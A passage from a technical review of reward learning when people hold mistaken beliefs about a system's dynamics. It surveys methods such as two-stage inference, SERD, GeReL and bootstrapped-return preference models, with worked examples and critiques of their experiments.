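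Reddy and colleagues first tested the algorithm on simulated users, whose beliefs they could set and then try to recover. Each of the 49 squares in a 7-by-7 grid was the target in one task, and each task had 1,000 demonstrations. One user confused the four movement buttons in the same way everywhere, while another confused them differently in different places. The estimate of T_H became more accurate as the number of tasks grew, and the consistent confusion was much easier to recover. Restricting T_H to the outcomes of real actions sometimes helped with the consistent confusion, but its effect varied when the confusion changed from place to place.

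A third simulated user steered a moving point towards a target. The user thought that the arrow keys set the point's velocity and that the point had no inertia, when the keys set its acceleration. This user kept overshooting the target or leaving the area. The algorithm recovered both misconceptions and left the parts of the dynamics that the user had right unchanged. The conditions were favourable, because the algorithm had 49,000 demonstrations and a small linear model that could represent the user's beliefs exactly.

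Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference on the grid with the consistent mix-up. They trained a policy on each inferred reward and measured how much true reward it collected. Inverse reinforcement learning failed to learn a useful reward with T but learned an accurate one with the fitted T_H. Learning the beliefs and the reward together did better than random behaviour but much worse than two-stage learning. Much of the two-stage method's advantage probably comes from the known tasks.

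They then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, in which players have to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person made five unassisted attempts at each of nine landing sites, which were treated as separate tasks. The game has seven adjustable physics settings but no formula that the algorithm could use directly. Reddy and colleagues therefore drew 100 random combinations of settings and fitted a probability to each. Game speed mattered far more than the other six settings, and the best fit was slower than the real game. A slower game has weaker forces, so the players were steering as if they underestimated gravity.

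Each person also played 45 episodes with assistance. They landed successfully more often and crashed less often, and both differences were large relative to the variation between players (F(1, 11) = 109.6 and 126.3, p < 0.0001). On a seven-point scale, average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement that it carried out their actions rose from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not statistically significant. A larger rise for intended actions is what one would hope for, because the system replaces a player's key presses with what the player meant.

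Some people played with assistance before they had produced any unassisted data, so Reddy and colleagues helped each player with a T_H fitted to earlier players, then compared it with a fit to the player's own attempts. The two matched, which suggests that the players shared a misconception. The comparison is fairly coarse, however, because the fit depended mostly on one setting.

The improvement shows that the fitted T_H was useful, but not that the players believed it. Someone who understood the physics but reacted too slowly would also play as if the game were slower than it is. Assisted players performed 84 actions a minute, compared with 18 without help, and the spacecraft moved 30% more slowly on average, so the assistance may have helped partly by giving players more time. A reviewer similarly asked whether time pressure alone could explain the simulated users' mistakes. Reddy and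 colleagues note that people who know the real dynamics may still plan with a simpler version because exact planning is too demanding.

Whether the fitted T_H reflects a false belief or slow reactions hardly matters for assistance, but it could matter for reward inference. A false belief about gravity would also distort how a player judges a recording of someone else's landing, but slow reactions would not. If the player's errors come from slow reactions, a learner that fits T_H to the player's own landings and then uses it to interpret those judgments could correct for a mistake the player is not making. The human experiment tested only assistance, so it cannot settle this.

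### Asking people about the dynamics

A designer could also avoid the need for known rewards by asking people what they expect to happen. The slip ratings in the elf trial were a simple version of this. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, describe how to train a whole dynamics model from judgements of plausibility. An annotator compares two clips and picks the more physically realistic one. The learner fits the Bradley–Terry model, but the score of a clip σ is its log-likelihood under the dynamics model, T̂, where preference learning normally uses its reward:

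ℓ(σ) = Σ_t log T̂(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t)

P(first clip is more realistic) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ₂) − ℓ(σ₁)))

The wording of the question can change which clip an annotator prefers. If one clip shows a robot reaching its goal quickly by passing through a wall, an annotator asked to judge success at the task may prefer that clip, while one asked to judge realism will reject it.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues want to recover T, the true dynamics. They are concerned about an agent that plans inside a learned simulator and exploits its errors, such as a wall wrongly modeled as passable. Their algorithm, RENEW, trains several copies of the simulator and concentrates its questions on the states where the copies disagree most.

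In the experiments, a program rather than a person supplied every label by choosing whichever transition was closer to the real one. Even with these perfect answers, learning the dynamics from scratch took about a million labels to reach an error comparable to that of a model trained on 1,000 observed transitions. Repairing an existing simulator took far fewer labels. The table shows the percentage of maze transitions that the simulator predicted correctly before and after 1,600 labels.

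| Maze size | Before repair | Questions spread evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 100,000 evenly spread labels raised the simulator's error from 0.0377 to 0.0428. RENEW reduced the error to 0.0257. In two simple control tasks with continuous states, however, evenly spread questions worked better than RENEW when each question compared two candidates.

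If people supplied the labels, the same procedure would estimate T_H, because annotators can report only what seems plausible to them. Bhamidipaty and colleagues rely on people being right about obvious violations, such as objects passing through walls. Reddy and colleagues cite evidence that people ignore or underestimate inertia. Together, these claims imply that a simulator trained on human judgements would reproduce people's subtler mistakes. A designer who wants T_H needs the judgements to reveal those mistakes. A designer who needs both models should keep them separate and learn T from recorded transitions where possible.

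On the two-route floor, the annotator could compare a dry crossing of the short route with a slip. Under the formula, they would choose the dry crossing with probability 1 − p. Someone who believed the slip chance was 0.1 would choose it 90% of the time, and the person in the example would choose it half the time. These frequencies would reveal p without any known reward, but only if people answer in proportion to their beliefs. An annotator who always picked the more likely outcome would give the same answers at a slip chance of 0.1 as at 0.4. Plausibility judgements therefore have a problem similar to the one with β, and the experiments with a perfect labeller could not show how serious it is.

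### Where two-stage learning breaks down

Many applications have no tasks with known rewards. Reddy and colleagues say that their algorithm can in principle run without them, but that finding the right T_H is then usually too difficult. *Supervised Reward Inference* explains more generally that the same behaviour fits many combinations of a reward and a way of acting on it, so a learner must either assume how people act or learn it from tasks with known rewards.

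Announcing a reward does not guarantee that people will pursue it. A reviewer of Reddy and colleagues' paper asked how anyone would make a person optimise a given reward outside a game. Suppose the person finds slipping embarrassing and treats the announced penalty of 4 as if it were 6. They now choose each route half the time, and the learner infers that they believe the slip chance is 0.75. If the penalty of 10 in the original task already includes any embarrassment, the learner then infers a penalty of about 6.7 for that task. The learner has treated an unannounced preference as a belief, which is the reverse of the error that two-stage learning is supposed to prevent.

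The person's beliefs must also stay the same between the known tasks and the new one. Reddy and colleagues assume this, and consider it reasonable for someone who has practised with a system and still finds it unintuitive. But the known tasks can teach the person about the dynamics. If the person watches the robot cross safely several times and lowers their estimate of the slip chance from 0.5 to 0.3, they then choose each route equally often on the original task. A learner that still uses 0.5 infers a penalty of 6 instead of 10.

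One of the monkeys that Golub and colleagues studied in 2015 provides direct evidence of such changes. When the researchers altered how its brain activity moved the cursor, its estimated beliefs shifted towards the new dynamics, and they shifted back when the researchers restored the old ones. Experience reduced the mismatch each time but did not remove it. The researchers tracked these shifts by refitting the model to the latest 48 trials. However, they had recordings from tens of neurons, and a model fitted to the cursor's movements alone could not explain the errors, so tracking a person's changing beliefs from a few button presses may be much harder.

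Even if the person's beliefs stay constant, the known tasks may not cover the situations that matter later. Watching someone steer on dry ground reveals little about what they expect on ice. Describing the beliefs with a few parameters helps the estimate extend to new situations, but only if the person's beliefs follow the same pattern there. Reddy and colleagues used only a few parameters in their continuous tasks, and they say that larger models would need better ways to choose among the beliefs that fit the observed behavior.

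Errors in the estimated beliefs cause errors in the estimated reward. With 100 choices on the cheap task, the estimated slip chance has a standard error of about 0.06. An estimate one standard error too low gives a penalty of 11.3, and one standard error too high gives 9.0. More choices on the original task cannot narrow this range, because the learner no longer updates T_H. Joint estimators can also use those choices to revise the beliefs, so they may reach a different answer from the same data.

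At the true slip chance of 0.1, the robot takes the wrong route only if the inferred penalty exceeds 30, which would require an estimated slip chance below about 0.17. Errors of the size above are therefore harmless here, but they would matter on a floor where the two routes were nearly equal in value. Skalse and Abate proved that even an exact estimate of T_H would leave an unrestricted reward ambiguous.

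One way to avoid passing errors between stages is to skip the belief model. *Supervised Reward Inference* trains a network on behaviour paired with known rewards to predict the reward directly. On a grid-world benchmark, it matched or beat a method that first learned how demonstrators plan and then used this to infer the reward from their behaviour. The paper suggests that learning the planner was the bottleneck. But direct prediction needs a lot of data. In a simulated reaching task, the trained robot covered 93% of the distance to the goal when the network had learned from 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each, but only 50% with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each. Direct prediction also gives no estimate of T_H, which an agent would need to carry out a person's intended action or to behave as they expect.

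## Learning the beliefs and the reward together

Joint learning estimates T_H and r_H from the same data, so it doesn't need the tasks with known rewards that two-stage learning depends on. But it needs some other way to tell a strong dislike from a pessimistic belief, because choices on the two-route floor reveal only the product of the believed slip chance and the penalty.

A wider range of choices can settle the question. Suppose the person also chooses between a steep ramp, where the robot is certain to slip, and a detour worth −9. The ramp is worth −1 minus the penalty. If the person takes the detour 88% of the time, the log-odds are 2, so the penalty must be 10. The original choices then imply a believed slip chance of 0.5. This method requires neither number in advance, but it assumes that the person understands the ramp. Someone who thought the robot would slip there only half the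 time would make the same choices if the penalty were 20, and the learner would get both numbers wrong.

### Three sets of parameters in one likelihood

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) introduced a joint method called SERD, mainly to address a shortage of data. Demonstrators mostly stay in places that suit them, so recordings contain few transitions from anywhere else. But when someone avoids an area, that is also evidence about what they expect to happen there, and estimating the dynamics only from recorded transitions leaves that evidence unused.

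SERD has separate parameters for the reward (θ_R), the demonstrator's believed dynamics (θ_H) and the real dynamics (θ_T). It looks for the values that make the recorded trajectories most probable. Apart from a constant for the starting states, the log-likelihood is

L(θ) = Σ_t [ log π(a_t | s_t; θ_R, θ_H) + log T(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t; θ_T) ]

where the sum covers every step of every demonstration. The demonstrator's reward and beliefs determine the actions, and the real dynamics determine what happens next. The policy π comes from the soft Bellman equations.

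SERD climbs this function by gradient ascent. For any parameter θ_i, the effect on the log-probability of an action is

∂ log π(a | s) / ∂θ_i = ∂Q(s, a) / ∂θ_i − Σ_a′ π(a′ | s) ∂Q(s, a′) / ∂θ_i

So a change in a parameter makes an action more likely if it raises that action's value by more than the average for the state. The effect on the value itself, which Herman and colleagues call the soft Q-gradient, has three parts:

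∂Q(s, a) / ∂θ_i = ∂r_H(s, a) / ∂θ_i
+ γ Σ_s′ [∂T_H(s′ | s, a) / ∂θ_i] V(s′)
+ γ Σ_s′ T_H(s′ | s, a) Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) ∂Q(s′, a′) / ∂θ_i

The first line is the direct change in reward. The second applies when the parameter changes a belief, which shifts probability towards better or worse states. The third carries both effects back from later steps. On the two-route floor, raising the believed slip chance by 0.01 lowers the value of the short route by 0.1, and so does raising the penalty by 0.2. The gradient points towards a better fit, but the choices on this floor provide no evidence for one change over the other.

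The derivative of Q appears on both sides, so finding it for each parameter means solving a linear system with one equation per state–action pair. Solving these systems directly takes on the order of N(|S||A|)³ operations for N parameters, |S| states and |A| actions. SERD can instead start from a guess and apply the formula repeatedly, which takes on the order of N(|S||A|)² operations per pass. Herman and colleagues prove that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the procedure converges to the only solution.

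For a grid with 400 cells and five actions, one direct solution takes about as much computation as 2,000 passes. At γ = 0.99, about 690 passes are enough to reduce the error to a thousandth of its initial value. The learner also has to re-solve the person's planning problem every time the parameters change, although it can start from the previous solution. This limits SERD in its original form to problems with a manageable number of discrete states.

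Economists had used a similar procedure since the 1980s. Rawat and Rust describe the nested fixed point algorithm, which maximises the same kind of likelihood and also re-solves the planning problem for each trial set of parameters. The usual economic version has only one set of dynamics because it assumes rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities.

SERD's formulation does not require that assumption, but if θ_H and θ_T are separate, the likelihood splits into two unrelated problems. The recorded transitions determine only θ_T, and the learner has to infer both the reward and the beliefs from the actions alone. Watching the robot slip on 10% of its crossings then gives the learner no information about what the person expected.

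Herman and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their experiments by assuming that the demonstrator knew the real dynamics, so they never tested SERD on a false belief. Their simulated demonstrator crossed a grid based on a satellite image, with a reward that favoured roads and a goal. Moves succeeded with probability 0.8 on open terrain and 0.3 in forest, so a shortcut through the trees was risky. The learner had to estimate two reward weights and 45 parameters describing the outcomes of moves.

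SERD predicted new demonstrations better than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with dynamics estimated from the recorded transitions, and it estimated the dynamics more accurately. The improvement in prediction was statistically significant with more than three demonstrations, or more than 12 when the researchers moved the learned reward and dynamics to a second map. These results support the original idea that actions contain useful evidence about rarely visited places, at least when the demonstrator's beliefs are correct.

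If the person is mistaken about the dynamics, the shared dynamics would bring back the matched-dynamics assumption and the inflated penalty on the two-route floor. Herman and colleagues suggest that comparing the two sets of dynamics could produce agents that outperform the demonstrator, but they left this to future work.

### Inferring beliefs from ratings

In 2020, Gong and Zhang tested joint learning on false beliefs. Their method, generalized reward learning (GeReL), learns from a person's ratings of the robot's behaviour, so the person can teach the robot without being able to control it. The robot generates random demonstrations under the true dynamics, which the learner knows, and the person scores each one.

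GeReL assumes that people rate behaviour by how closely it matches what they expected. For a demonstration with n steps, the predicted rating is

rating = g_max × [π_H(a₁ | s₁) × π_H(a₂ | s₂) × … × π_H(a_n | s_n)]^(1/n)

where g_max is the highest possible rating and π_H is the expected policy, computed from r_H and T_H. The expression in brackets, with its exponent, is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the person gives to the robot's actions. It prevents long demonstrations from scoring worse just because they multiply more probabilities together. One very surprising action still does a lot of damage. Four actions with probability 0.9 and one with 0.01 have an arithmetic mean of 0.72 but a geometric mean of 0.37. The actual rating then varies around the prediction with Gaussian noise of a known size.

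On the two-route floor with a maximum rating of 5, the long route would get 4.4 and the short route 0.6. The short route would get 0.6 whether or not the robot slipped, because the rating depends only on the decision. The formula can also give a flawless path a mediocre predicted rating, because when two moves are equally good, neither can have a probability above 0.5. A person would presumably give that path full marks.

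The learner infers the reward weights w and the transition probabilities Θ that the person believes in. The reward of a state is a sum of its features weighted by w, which has a Gaussian prior. In Θ, each state–action pair has its own distribution over next states, with a Dirichlet prior. A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1, so it can describe the learner's uncertainty about what the person thinks an action will do.

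Bayes' rule would give the exact distribution over w and Θ after the ratings, but it is too complicated to compute. GeReL approximates it with a simpler distribution, q(w) q(Θ), using a technique called variational inference. The centre of the Gaussian, μ, and the Dirichlet parameters are adjustable. Maximising the following quantity brings q as close as possible to the exact distribution:

ELBO = E_q[ log p(ratings, w, Θ) − log q(w, Θ) ]

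The gradient for μ is

E_q(w)[ ∇_μ log q(w) × ( E_q(Θ)[log p(ratings | w, Θ)] + log p(w) − log q(w) ) ]

and the gradient for each Dirichlet distribution has the same form. At each update, GeReL draws samples of w and Θ from q, works out the policy that a person with each sampled reward and belief would expect, and predicts that person's ratings. It then shifts q towards the samples that predict the real ratings well without straying too far from the priors. These estimates are noisy, so GeReL subtracts a correction that averages zero and varies with the noise. It repeats the process until the estimates settle.

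GeReL writes q as a product, which treats the reward and the beliefs as independent even though they can compensate for each other. On the two-route floor, for example, a lower believed slip chance requires a higher penalty. A product cannot represent this dependence, so it will tend to concentrate near one combination of reward and beliefs and understate the uncertainty. The priors may determine which combination.

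### Recovering a false belief on a grid

Gong and Zhang tested GeReL with simulated people on a 7-by-7 grid. One corner had a reward weight of 5 and another had −5, and each corner also affected the reward of nearby cells. The robot's four commands were Up, Down, Left and Right. One group of simulated people believed that Up and Down were reversed. The other group held what Gong and Zhang call a rotated belief, in which Up moves the robot left, Down moves it right, Left moves it up and Right moves it down.

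They compared GeReL with a version of SERD adapted to ratings and with two learners that assumed the person knew the real commands. The first was GeReL−, which is GeReL with the beliefs fixed at the true dynamics. The second was maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which was given demonstrations generated from the person's policy. The table shows how far each estimate was from the truth, using straight-line distance for the reward and beliefs and KL divergence for the expected policy.

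| False belief | Method | Reward error | Belief error | Expected-policy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up and Down reversed | GeReL | 12.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| | SERD variant | 16.43 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| | GeReL− | 26.72 | 0.56 | 1.46 |
| | Maximum entropy | 23.32 | 0.56 | 1.68 |
| Rotated | GeReL | 12.61 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| | SERD variant | 17.62 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| | GeReL− | 23.96 | 0.91 | 1.43 |
| | Maximum entropy | 28.02 | 0.91 | 1.55 |

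GeReL recovered both false beliefs almost exactly, and its belief error was about 90% smaller than that of the learners that assumed the true dynamics. Its reward error was only about 50% smaller, partly because the measure counts a reward with the right pattern but the wrong scale as an error, even if it leads to the same best policy. Both GeReL and the SERD variant found the right pattern of rewards.

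The learners that ignored the false belief found nearly the opposite reward. Suppose the person wants the robot in the top-right corner but mistakenly thinks the Up and Down commands are swapped. They expect the robot to use Down and Right, so they rate demonstrations with those commands highly. Those commands take the robot to the bottom-right corner, and a learner that assumes the person knows this infers that the bottom-right corner is the goal. The learned reward map is therefore flipped from top to bottom, which swaps the good and bad corners if both are on the left or both are on the right.

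The rotated belief swaps Up with Left and Down with Right, which flips the map across a diagonal. A goal in the top-right corner appears to be in the bottom-left. A goal in the top-left corner would still appear in the top-left, so the harm from ignoring this belief depends on where the goal is.

Joint learning can distinguish the true explanation from the flipped one because the flipped one doesn't fit perfectly. When the robot is in the top row, a person who wants the top-right corner expects it to go Right. If they knew the commands and wanted the bottom-right corner, they would consider Down as good as Right. Ratings of moves along the edges can therefore reveal the false belief if they are precise enough to show how strongly the person prefers one move to another.

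The simulated people judged the robot's commands and learned nothing from watching the results. A real person who saw the robot move down would probably rate the movement, and would soon realise what the Down command did. The experiment is therefore a better model of misunderstandings that a demonstration does not expose than of confusion about what a button does. GeReL's advantage over the SERD variant may also be exaggerated, because the simulated ratings probably followed GeReL's own model of how people rate. Gong and Zhang instead attribute the advantage to the soft Bellman equations, which smooth the reward that SERD learns.

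### Umbrellas and spilled coffee

Gong and Zhang then studied real people's beliefs about a robot that fetches coffee. In the rain, the robot can carry an umbrella to stay dry, but this makes it more likely to spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other saw a wheeled one. The researchers had set the dynamics so that the humanoid was less likely to spill. They recruited 20 people for each group through an online marketplace, then excluded those who failed an attention check or finished in under three minutes, which left 12 in each group.

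Before watching any demonstrations, participants answered two questions on five-point scales. They thought the umbrella was more likely to cause a spill with the humanoid (3.58 on average, against 2.92 for the wheeled robot, p = 0.047), when a spill was actually more likely with the wheeled robot. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83, p = 0.027). Gong and Zhang then had participants rate only seven demonstrations, so that they would not learn much about the robot as they watched.

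GeReL inferred from the ratings that people expected more spills from the humanoid and cared more about keeping it dry, consistent with their answers. GeReL− inferred the opposite preference. A likely reason is that people who expect the umbrella to cause spills will accept it only if they care a lot about rain. A learner that assumes the humanoid rarely spills would infer less concern about rain from the same ratings.

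A sample of this size provides only some evidence that appearance affects what people expect of a robot. The researchers excluded 40% of the people they recruited. Neither difference would have been significant under the usual correction for two comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.025. The check on GeReL is also weak, because it tests only whether GeReL gets the direction of two group differences right, and random guesses would do that a quarter of the time. The study cannot show whether GeReL recovers an individual's beliefs or how large its errors are.

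The robot's appearance seems to have changed the participants' goals as well as their beliefs. This strengthens the case for joint learning, since a designer could not safely assume that people want the same thing from both robots. But it also means that, unlike the elf trial, the study did not isolate the effect of a false belief.

### Training a planner for every possible belief

SERD and GeReL have to solve a new planning problem for each new reward or belief they evaluate. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) do most of this planning in advance. To explain why animals often behave suboptimally, they assume that an animal chooses the best actions according to its own model of the world, which may be wrong.

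They also allow for an animal that cannot see the state of the world directly and has to estimate its position from noisy perceptions, which the experimenter never observes. The animal's model therefore includes the reward, the dynamics and the reliability of its own senses, all described by a vector of parameters, θ.

The method starts by training a neural network to act well for every value of θ in a chosen range. The network receives θ as an input, and the researchers draw a new value for each training episode. They then hold the network fixed and search for the θ that best explains the recorded behaviour:

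1. Start with a guess for θ.
2. Use it to sample many sequences of perceptions that the animal might have had, and work out what the animal would have believed about its position after each one.
3. Adjust θ to make the sampled perceptions and the recorded actions more probable.
4. Repeat the last two steps with the new θ.

Kwon and colleagues tested this on a simulated version of a task that neuroscientists use with animals. A "firefly" flashes briefly on the ground, and the agent has to steer to where it was and stop. The ground has no landmarks, so the agent has to track its position from the apparent motion of the surface. From 500 attempts, each with about 5 to 15 recorded steps, the method closely recovered the simulated agent's parameters. An animal can complete hundreds of attempts, so this amount of data is realistic.

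The simulated agent belonged to the same family of agents that the network had learned to imitate. A real animal might not, and the method would then return the closest member of the family, even if its parameters were misleading. The researchers also need to know in advance which rewards and dynamics are possible. They can design a laboratory task with this in mind, but listing the possibilities would be much harder for a household robot.

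### Assuming that the person is mostly right

Another way to choose between explanations is to assume that the person's beliefs are probably close to the truth. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this assumption into a prior. Their method maximises the average, over the recorded steps, of

log π(a | s) + λ log T_H(s′ | s, a)

The first term is higher when the learned reward and beliefs explain the person's actions, and the second is higher when those beliefs would have predicted the recorded transitions. The weight λ sets how accurate the learner assumes the person's beliefs are. At λ = 1, the objective is the likelihood used in SERD's experiments, where the believed and real dynamics were the same. Near λ = 0, it resembles SERD's general form, in which the recorded transitions provide no information about the person's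 beliefs.

Wei and colleagues explain that without the second term, the learner can make the demonstrator's actions look attractive either by raising the reward of the states they lead to or by exaggerating the chance that they lead to good states. It therefore can't tell a high reward from overly optimistic beliefs. In a 5-by-5 grid with λ = 0.001, for example, the learned dynamics included impossible diagonal moves, most of which pointed towards the goal.

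Each cell's reward in this grid was the logarithm of the probability that it was the goal, so a perfect learner would have given the top-right corner a probability of 1. Joint learning gave it 0.21 at λ = 0.001, 0.43 at λ = 0.5 and 0.41 at λ = 10. A learner that first fitted the dynamics to the recorded transitions and then held them fixed gave it 0.36. Joint learning therefore did better only when the prior was strong enough.

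A large λ also discourages the learner from going to places with little recorded data. T_H has to match the recorded transitions where there are any, but elsewhere the learner can still change T_H, and it does so in the way that makes its own policy look worst. On a standard set of simulated walking and running tasks, with 10 expert demonstrations each, the two versions of the method beat existing methods in six of nine settings and came close to the best in two more. The more exact version was less stable in training.

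None of these experiments involved a person with mistaken beliefs. The pessimism about unfamiliar places helps an agent that has to act with limited data, but it isn't evidence of what the demonstrator believed. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of a prior for biased people to future work.

Their own prior could do harm in that case. On the two-route floor, the slip chance and the penalty cannot be separated using the choices alone, so the second term determines the estimates. That term favours the true slip chance, so the learner again infers a penalty of 50 for any λ above zero. The prior has much less influence when something else constrains the reward. If the learner knows that the penalty is 10, it estimates the believed slip chance as 0.48 at λ = 1 and 0.40 at λ = 10, so it still detects most of the false belief.

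### Restricting what people might believe

The prior has so much influence because behaviour provides far fewer numbers than are needed to specify beliefs. For a 7-by-7 grid with four actions, Rawat and Rust count 147 independent probabilities in a policy. The discount factor, reward and beliefs that might explain that policy contain 9,752 numbers if nothing restricts them. Even if the learner knows that the person expects the robot to stay put or move to a neighbouring cell, the person's beliefs still contain 672 unknown probabilities.

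Economists have looked for assumptions that supply the missing information. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes work by An, Hu and Xiao that recovers subjective beliefs without assuming rational expectations. If decisions continue indefinitely, they assume that people have accurate beliefs about one of the state variables. The ramp example relied on a similar assumption. If there is a final decision, they assume instead that rewards and transition probabilities stay the same over time. Choices at the last step reflect only the immediate reward, since there is no future to consider. Earlier choices can then reveal what people expect to happen next.

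The same survey reports that researchers studying real companies found significant evidence that Burger King had biased beliefs. Assuming unbiased beliefs led to a substantial underestimate of the effect of competition. Compared with the coffee study, this is better evidence that ignoring false beliefs can distort conclusions about real decision-makers, although beliefs about a competitor may work differently from beliefs about a machine.

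*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) takes a different kind of restriction from psychology, the theory that people plan with simplified models of the world because their attention is limited. Under this theory, someone who steers a robot across a patch of ice may have left the ice out of their plan. The learner then has to work out which details the person overlooks, which is a much smaller problem than estimating every probability the person believes. But limited attention would not explain the person on the two-route floor, who has noticed the risk of slipping and overestimates it.

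## Separating goals from beliefs with a learned value term

Joint learning has to estimate what the person believes about each action before it can correct for those beliefs, and people's behaviour rarely provides enough information to do this. In 2024, Marklund and Van Roy proposed a method that does not estimate T_H. A person chooses between pairs of clips, and the learner fits two functions to the choices, a reward for what happens during a clip and a value for the state where the clip ends. The value function accounts for what the person expects to happen next, whether or not they are correct. The learner then discards the value function and gives the agent only the reward.

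### Three ways to score a clip

A clip passes through states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_T, with an action a_t in every state before the last. The usual logistic formula converts the difference between two clips' scores into the probability of choosing one over the other. The models differ only in how they score a clip.

| Score | Formula | How the person's beliefs enter |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(s_t, a_t) | They do not |
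| Cumulative advantage | Σ [Q*(s_t, a_t) − V*(s_t)] | Through the optimal values Q* and V*, which the learner computes with T |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T) | Through V, which the learner fits to the choices |

Cumulative advantage is the negative of Knox and colleagues' regret score. In bootstrapped return, V is the person's own estimate of what will follow, which may be inaccurate.

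A ten-cell corridor can reproduce Marklund and Van Roy's example of the treasure and the grid that seems to wrap around. The robot starts in cell 2. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and reaching the treasure in cell 10 adds 20 and ends the task. The corridor has a wall at each end, but the person thinks that a robot leaving by the left end reappears in cell 10. One clip shows the robot taking one step left, to cell 1, and the other shows it taking two steps right, to cell 4.

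The partial returns are −1 and −2, so that model predicts a preference for the left clip with log-odds of 1, whatever the person believes. Under bootstrapped return, someone who knows about the wall expects the robot to earn another 11 from cell 1 and 14 from cell 4. The scores are then 10 and 12, so this person favours the right clip. The mistaken person expects another 19 from cell 1 and 16 from cell 4, so their scores are 18 and 14 and they favour the left clip with log-odds of 4.

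Cumulative advantage also gives log-odds of 4, because both clips start in the same cell and every move is deterministic. But a learner that uses this score, and whose dynamics model includes the wall, has to account for the person seeing nothing wrong with moving left, even from cell 1. Pushing against a wall can be the best action only if it is rewarding in itself, so the learner infers a reward for it and the robot pushes against the wall.

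A learner that uses bootstrapped return can give cell 1 a high value instead of a high reward. It can tell the two apart because a clip's return includes the reward at every step but the value only once, where the clip ends. If the person wanted the robot in cell 1, they would prefer clips in which it stayed there. With enough varied clips, the learner finds the step penalty and the treasure, discards the learned value V, and plans with the real dynamics. The robot goes right and earns 12.

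This need not contradict Skalse and Abate's proof that even perfect knowledge of T_H cannot guarantee a usable reward, because the proof concerns behaviour planned under T_H, whereas clips also show outcomes. Marklund and Van Roy say that their method relies heavily on seeing these outcomes. On the two-route floor, a person could compare one trip with a slip (−11) and three trips by the long route (−12), all ending at the goal. They would choose the trip with the slip with log-odds of 1, or 73% of the time, whatever they believed about the chance of slipping. If the penalty for slipping were 50 instead of 10, they would almost never choose it.

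### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy give conditions under which this separation always works. They consider a preference between lotteries, written ≽, and a preference between clips, written ≽_clip. Lotteries are probability distributions over endless futures. The agent should serve the preference between lotteries, but nobody can report it directly.

The first axiom requires that some reward r_H represents the person's preferences between lotteries:

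ℓ ≽ ℓ′ if and only if lim_(γ→1) [v_γ(ℓ) − v_γ(ℓ′)] ≥ 0

Here v_γ(ℓ) is the expected discounted sum of r_H under lottery ℓ. In effect, the person ranks futures by average reward per step and breaks ties by the total gained or lost along the way.

The second axiom connects the two kinds of preference. The person imagines each clip continuing under some policy π_H and some dynamics T_H, and judges the clip by the result:

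h ≽_clip h′ if and only if F(h) ≽ F(h′)

F(h) is the lottery that begins with clip h and then follows π_H and T_H. The imagined process must have a unique stationary distribution, so the long-run share of time in each state does not depend on where the process starts. Neither π_H nor T_H has to be correct, so V also captures mistakes about the agent's policy. Dandekar and colleagues study these mistakes directly.

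If both axioms hold, the Alignment Theorem has two parts:

1. Some pair (r, V) reproduces every preference between clips through the bootstrapped return.
2. In every pair that does so, r ranks lotteries exactly as r_H does.

To prove the first part, let r̄ be the average reward per step in the imagined process, and subtract it from every reward. The worth of a clip and its imagined future is then

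Σ_(t<T) [r_H(s_t, a_t) − r̄] + Ṽ(s_T)

Ṽ(s_T) adds up how far later rewards are above or below the average. The sum is finite because the process settles to that average. The whole expression is a bootstrapped return with r_H − r̄ as the reward.

The second part requires a proof that every reward that fits equals r_H multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Marklund and Van Roy compare clips that end in the same state, so that V cancels. Suppose one candidate reward places a state–action pair 60% of the way from the worst pair to the best, and another places it 40% of the way. One long clip repeats this pair, and another mixes the best and worst pairs at random in equal shares. The first candidate ranks the repeated pair above the mixture and the second ranks it below, so they cannot both match the person's choices.

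The person's beliefs affect the reward only through r̄. The stationary-distribution condition makes r̄ a single number, so it shifts every reward equally and cannot favour one endless future over another. Without the condition, the shift could vary between states. For example, someone might believe that a robot that falls into a pit stays there forever and earns less per step than it would elsewhere. No finite V can represent this belief, because the total loss grows without limit. The theorem therefore does not cover people who think some mistakes are irreversible, even though they may care most about those mistakes.

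The constant is also harmless only if the task never ends. Knox and colleagues point out that changing a reward of −1 per step to +1 makes an agent avoid the goal that would end its task. Suppose a person values each step at the goal at 1 and everything else at 0, and expects the robot to reach the goal and stay there. Then r̄ is 1, and the recovered reward is 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere. If the robot could end the task by leaving through a door, the recovered reward would make it leave whenever the door was closer than the goal. The original reward gives it no reason to leave. Comparing clips of equal length does not solve the problem, because adding a constant to every step does not affect the person's choices between them.

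### What the comparisons must contain

The theorem assumes that the learner eventually sees a preference between every pair of sequences, including impossible ones, such as a robot stepping left from the same cell over and over. Real datasets cover far fewer pairs. For example, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) assumes in its experiments with people that both clips in a pair start in the same state.

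This restriction leaves part of the reward undetermined. Choose any function Φ of the state and change both learned functions as follows:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

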